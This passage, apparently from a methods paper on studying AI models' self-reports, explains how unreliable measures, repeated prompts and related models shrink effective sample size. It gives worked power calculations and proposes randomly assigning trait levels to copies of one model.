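Unreliable measures further increase the number of models a study needs. Reversing the earlier correction for noise gives the expected correlation, which is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is .30, the self-report scores have a reliability of .90 and the behavioral scores .60. The expected correlation is then .30 × √(.90 × .60), or .22, and the study needs about 160 models. Longer behavioral tests can bring this number back towards 85 but not below it, because even a study with perfect measures would need 85 models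 to detect a correlation of .30.

Researchers can't make up the shortfall by giving the same models more prompts. Suppose 25 models each answer under 20 prompts, for 500 rows of data, and 90% of the variation in both self-report and behavior is between models. If there are *n* models and *m* prompts, and *ρ*<sub>x</sub> and *ρ*<sub>y</sub> are those two shares, the rows are worth roughly

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*<sub>x</sub>*ρ*<sub>y</sub>)

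independent respondents when the two measures are unrelated. In this case that is 500 / (1 + 19 × .81), or about 31. An analyst who treated all 500 rows as independent would call a correlation of .09 significant, when it should have to reach about .36.

Related models cause the same problem, since models from one developer often share training data and methods. If 24 models come from six developers, four from each, and 70% of the variation in both measures is between developers, the 24 models provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. Vaugrante and colleagues report a rank correlation of .79 between harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness across 15 models, but these are five versions of each of three related models. The correlation largely reflects the effects of making the models harmful and then retraining them.

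Random assignment can get around the shortage of independent models. Researchers could make 160 copies of one model and train each to have a randomly chosen level of fair dealing, much as Plunkett and colleagues drew random weights for each character. The copies would share a starting point, but their assigned levels would be independent, so all 160 would count as separate cases in a test of whether self-reports change with the assigned level. The result would apply only to that base model and that kind of training. Researchers would still have to test existing models from different developers to find out whether those models describe their own differences accurately.
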